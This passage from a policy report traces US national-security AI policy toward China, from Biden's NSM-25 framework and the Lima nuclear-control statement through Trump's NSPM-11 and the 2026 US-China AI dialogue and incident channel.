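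This is plausible for the prohibitions. From a short list of banned uses, an official can infer that everything else is at least open for discussion. It is less convincing for the safeguards, which require extra assessments, tests and reviews. The waiver rule covered cases where a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", so its drafters evidently expected some safeguards to slow agencies down.

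Neither Sullivan nor the officials on the call gave any figures or named a project that unclear rules had delayed. Breaking Defense called the idea "a big bet", which seems about right. A fair test would have compared how long agencies took to approve AI systems before and after April 2025. The Trump administration took the opposite view when it replaced the memorandum in 2026, revoking guardrails it considered too restrictive, as Breaking Defense reported. This doesn't prove the argument wrong, since the new administration could also have been wrong about what was slowing agencies down.

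### The contrast with China

Sullivan said that America's rivals were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles and responsibilities and values". He thought this made the competition harder but did not justify dropping the limits, which he believed helped the United States move faster. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, was more worried. He told Just Security that China would not respect American guardrails, so the United States should be careful not to restrict itself too much. His concern is much harder to answer if Sullivan was wrong about the limits' effect on speed.

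Some of the prohibitions, such as those on tracking people for their speech or inferring ethnicity from faces, distinguished US policy from the repression that Sullivan attributed to China. But the framework protected foreigners less well, and two of its rules did little for Chinese citizens in China. The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights covered only rights under the Constitution and US law. Many activities that the civilian rules treated as risky, such as monitoring social media, counted as high-impact only if they took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned immigration.

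For military AI, officials pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* explains that signatories agree that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command, and that states should minimise accidents and unintended bias. The declaration is not binding, but the framework ordered American agencies to follow it whenever they used AI in military contexts.

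China had not endorsed it. Amber Wang of the South China Morning Post wrote that China was "notably absent" when 45 countries joined in November 2023. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a total of 54 by the following March, and an official on the press call put it at around 60, still without China.

China also declined to join a similar document at a summit in Seoul in September 2024, six weeks before the memorandum. That text called for humans to make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Sixty-three countries adopted it, but India and Israel also stayed out, according to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Both have close ties to Washington, so refusing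 such a text is weak evidence that a government rejects everything in it. In November 2024, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is direct evidence that China does not reject everything in the text.

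## What the two governments did afterwards, from Lima to the 2026 dialogue

When Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024, five months after the Geneva talks, the two governments had discussed a second round but not held one. Jake Sullivan went to Beijing in August 2024 and held 14 hours of meetings, including with Xi Jinping, Wang Yi and Zhang Youxia, one of China's most senior generals. According to the White House transcript of his closing press conference, Sullivan listed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects, but gave no date or agenda. The visit did produce a definite plan for military contacts, a call between the American and Chinese commanders responsible for the region.

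The two sides also discussed technology restrictions. Sullivan described American policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. He was willing to explain the restrictions to the Chinese side at length, but he didn't negotiate over them. He said that China's position in private matched its public one, and that the two sides did not agree.

Neither government announced a second round of talks before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. It is unclear whether Beijing, Washington or the American election was the reason.

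### Lima, 16 November 2024

Biden and Xi met once more, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Lima, eleven days after Trump won the election. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting. They also agreed that their militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. The White House summary also includes the usual language about managing competition and Biden's "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure.

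This was the most specific agreement on AI that the two governments reached while Biden was president. It was also a shift for China, which had not endorsed a text with a similar commitment in Seoul two months earlier.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the nuclear clause that the White House had published 23 days before also covered the warnings and advice behind a president's decision, and orders to end nuclear use. A government could comply with the Lima sentence while letting an unsupervised machine judge whether missiles were on their way, as long as a person decided how to respond. Specialists probably worry most about the warning stage, because a leader with a few minutes to act depends heavily on the warning. The Lima statement also included no means of checking compliance. However, Xi had endorsed the Lima sentence, while the White House framework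 bound only American agencies.

The State Department had been asking China to make such a commitment since before Geneva, so both texts could easily have come from that older policy. Neither summary mentions the framework, and neither government described it as an opening offer that China then partly matched.

### Eighty-eight days

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only its 30-day and 45-day deadlines, for setting up a working group on buying AI and a coordinating group of chief AI officers, fell within his term. The framework's deadline for agencies to appoint those officers also passed before he left. The memorandum's later orders, including the State Department's strategy on international norms, came due under Trump.

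For most of the orders, there is no public evidence that anyone carried them out. The AI Safety Institute has the best record. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments, to test models for national security risks. It and its British counterpart also published test results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month and for OpenAI's o1 in December. These tests nominally fulfilled the memorandum's testing order months before the deadline, but the memorandum can't have prompted the Claude test, because Anthropic had released the model two days before Biden signed. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

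The State Department appears never to have published the strategy that was to include guidance on engaging with competitors. The memorandum did not require publication, so the lack of a published version is only weak evidence that the department never wrote one. Even if the department had finished a draft, it would have gone to a new administration that had not yet settled its policy towards Beijing.

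On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden's term ended, the Commerce Department issued the chip-export rule that Sullivan had previewed. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. The department also imposed its first controls on exporting the weights of the most capable closed models.

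Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Sullivan had wanted a policy that would attract developing countries while guarding the best technology, but his successors judged that the rule would drive those countries away. The older controls on sales to China did not depend on this rule and stayed in force.

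### The replacement

The memorandum remained in force until Trump signed NSPM-11 in June 2026. Section 3(f) of the new directive also rescinded "associated guidance", a phrase that covers the framework without naming it.

The administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It called NSM-25 outdated and said the memorandum had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet gives no example of a project the mandates delayed, so its claim that they burdened adoption is about as well supported as Sullivan's opposite claim that the rules would speed agencies up.

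| | NSM-25 and the framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | "Strategic competitors", none named | "Adversaries and strategic competitors", none named |
| Safety testing | Voluntary tests of companies' models, mainly through a civilian institute | Tests by security agencies of the systems they use, backed by contract terms |
| Limits on use | Nine prohibited uses, and safeguards for high-impact ones | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, with a fuller policy to follow |
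| Diplomacy | A State Department strategy, including guidance on competitors | A State Department strategy for allies and partners |

Trump's public text, like Biden's, doesn't mention China, although its tone is harder. Trump accuses competitors of using military and intelligence AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". He also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the State Department to share those findings with allies and partners and work with them against the threats. He ordered a classified annex within 90 days, so this directive, like Biden's, may be more explicit about China in its classified part.

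The AI Safety Institute tested new models for dangerous abilities, while the tests in NSPM-11 are meant to establish whether a system will work when a commander needs it and remain under control. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen describes the NSPM-11 approach as bringing testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract. Nguyen, who had been the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, also contrasts it with Biden's push for shared international norms.

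That assurance included protection against the government's own suppliers. Agencies had to make sure that no company could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or substantially change an AI system the military relied on. They also had to end contracts, subject to waivers, with firms that repeatedly acted against the directive's policies. Nguyen traces this to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Trump withdrew the government's detailed list of forbidden uses on the same day that he made it riskier for suppliers to insist on lists of their own.

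Section 3(c) gave the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to replace the framework with a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. Those rules were by then set out in a 2025 memorandum that had replaced M-24-10. Neither body appears to have published such a policy by early December, though a restricted version may exist. Trump told agencies to revise their internal rules once the new guidance came out, so some of Biden's safeguards may have remained in those rules for a time.

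The nuclear clause was removed along with the rest of the framework, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The loss of this written rule is weak evidence that policy changed, because American officials had supported human control of nuclear decisions before the framework existed.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights while giving agencies little information on how to protect them. EPIC also points out that the directive refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although the Constitution protects many noncitizens as well.

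Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon before joining the Council, set aside the White House's rhetoric and found "more continuity than change" in the directive, chiefly because both presidents held commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. He questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to do what it said. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead called the directive a "decisive shift" from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed.

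Horowitz is right about the aims. Biden also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster to stay ahead of rivals, and Trump also wrote that AI must obey the law. But the rules differ, because NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance mostly restates existing law, whereas Biden's framework also made agencies test high-impact systems before using them. The size of the change depends on the policy that was due in September.

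### "Super intelligence"

Trump had more to say to China about AI than Biden did, although the two directives alone would suggest the opposite. In May 2026, the month before he signed NSPM-11, he and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This case for dialogue is more self-interested than Sullivan's, and perhaps easier to make to an administration that prized competition.

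The talks began during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two countries' teams had discussed AI during economic consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled the American preparations. In 2024, American officials had tried to keep AI risk separate from commercial disputes.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on the night of 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026),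 used "artificial intelligence" instead.

The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. On paper, this went further than anything Biden's officials had obtained. The Geneva talks had produced an exchange of views, whereas a working channel would give each government something to do when a model went wrong. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs in the summit but reported analysts' view that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

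Chinese commentators expected the November round to fill in those details. The fullest discussion is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), from a commentary account associated with Chinese state television. It cited people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the two sides had very little time in September and so put off specific problems until November. It proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, since a reporting system is of little use if they disagree about when to report. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also called for more countries to have a say in governing AI.

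Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", an aim close to Sullivan's hope of countering misperceptions. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be more useful than a general discussion of risk, although testing methods can reveal what a country's models can do. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) observed that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

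### Shenzhen, and the missing round

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Biden's Commerce Department had taken a similar step shortly before the Woodside summit. But Trump was also allowing licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which Biden's rules had kept out, so the policy had not become stricter in every respect.

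Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and left the disputes over chips unresolved. The meeting's main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If his account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

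Bessent's wording was inconsistent, however. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers to both "any military decisions" and "major" military actions. The first would rule out missile defences that fire by themselves, which existing Pentagon policy allows, while the second might allow them. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

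Bessent also insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their technical lead because it was the best defence against cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models. Biden's officials had also distinguished between talking to China about AI and competing with it before the Geneva meeting.

At the summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails, but BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

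Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the dialogue planned for November took place, so there is no public list of participants and no reported result. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November, five days after the presidents had met, a column in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the dialogue as set for that month.

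In the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China–US AI dialogue should discuss next"), Gilad Abiri welcomed the incident channel as a good first step, but pointed out that it is used only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two countries' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent had offered to compare notes on testing, which is part of that subject, but an agreed requirement would be much harder to reconcile with what Trump had said in Shenzhen. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
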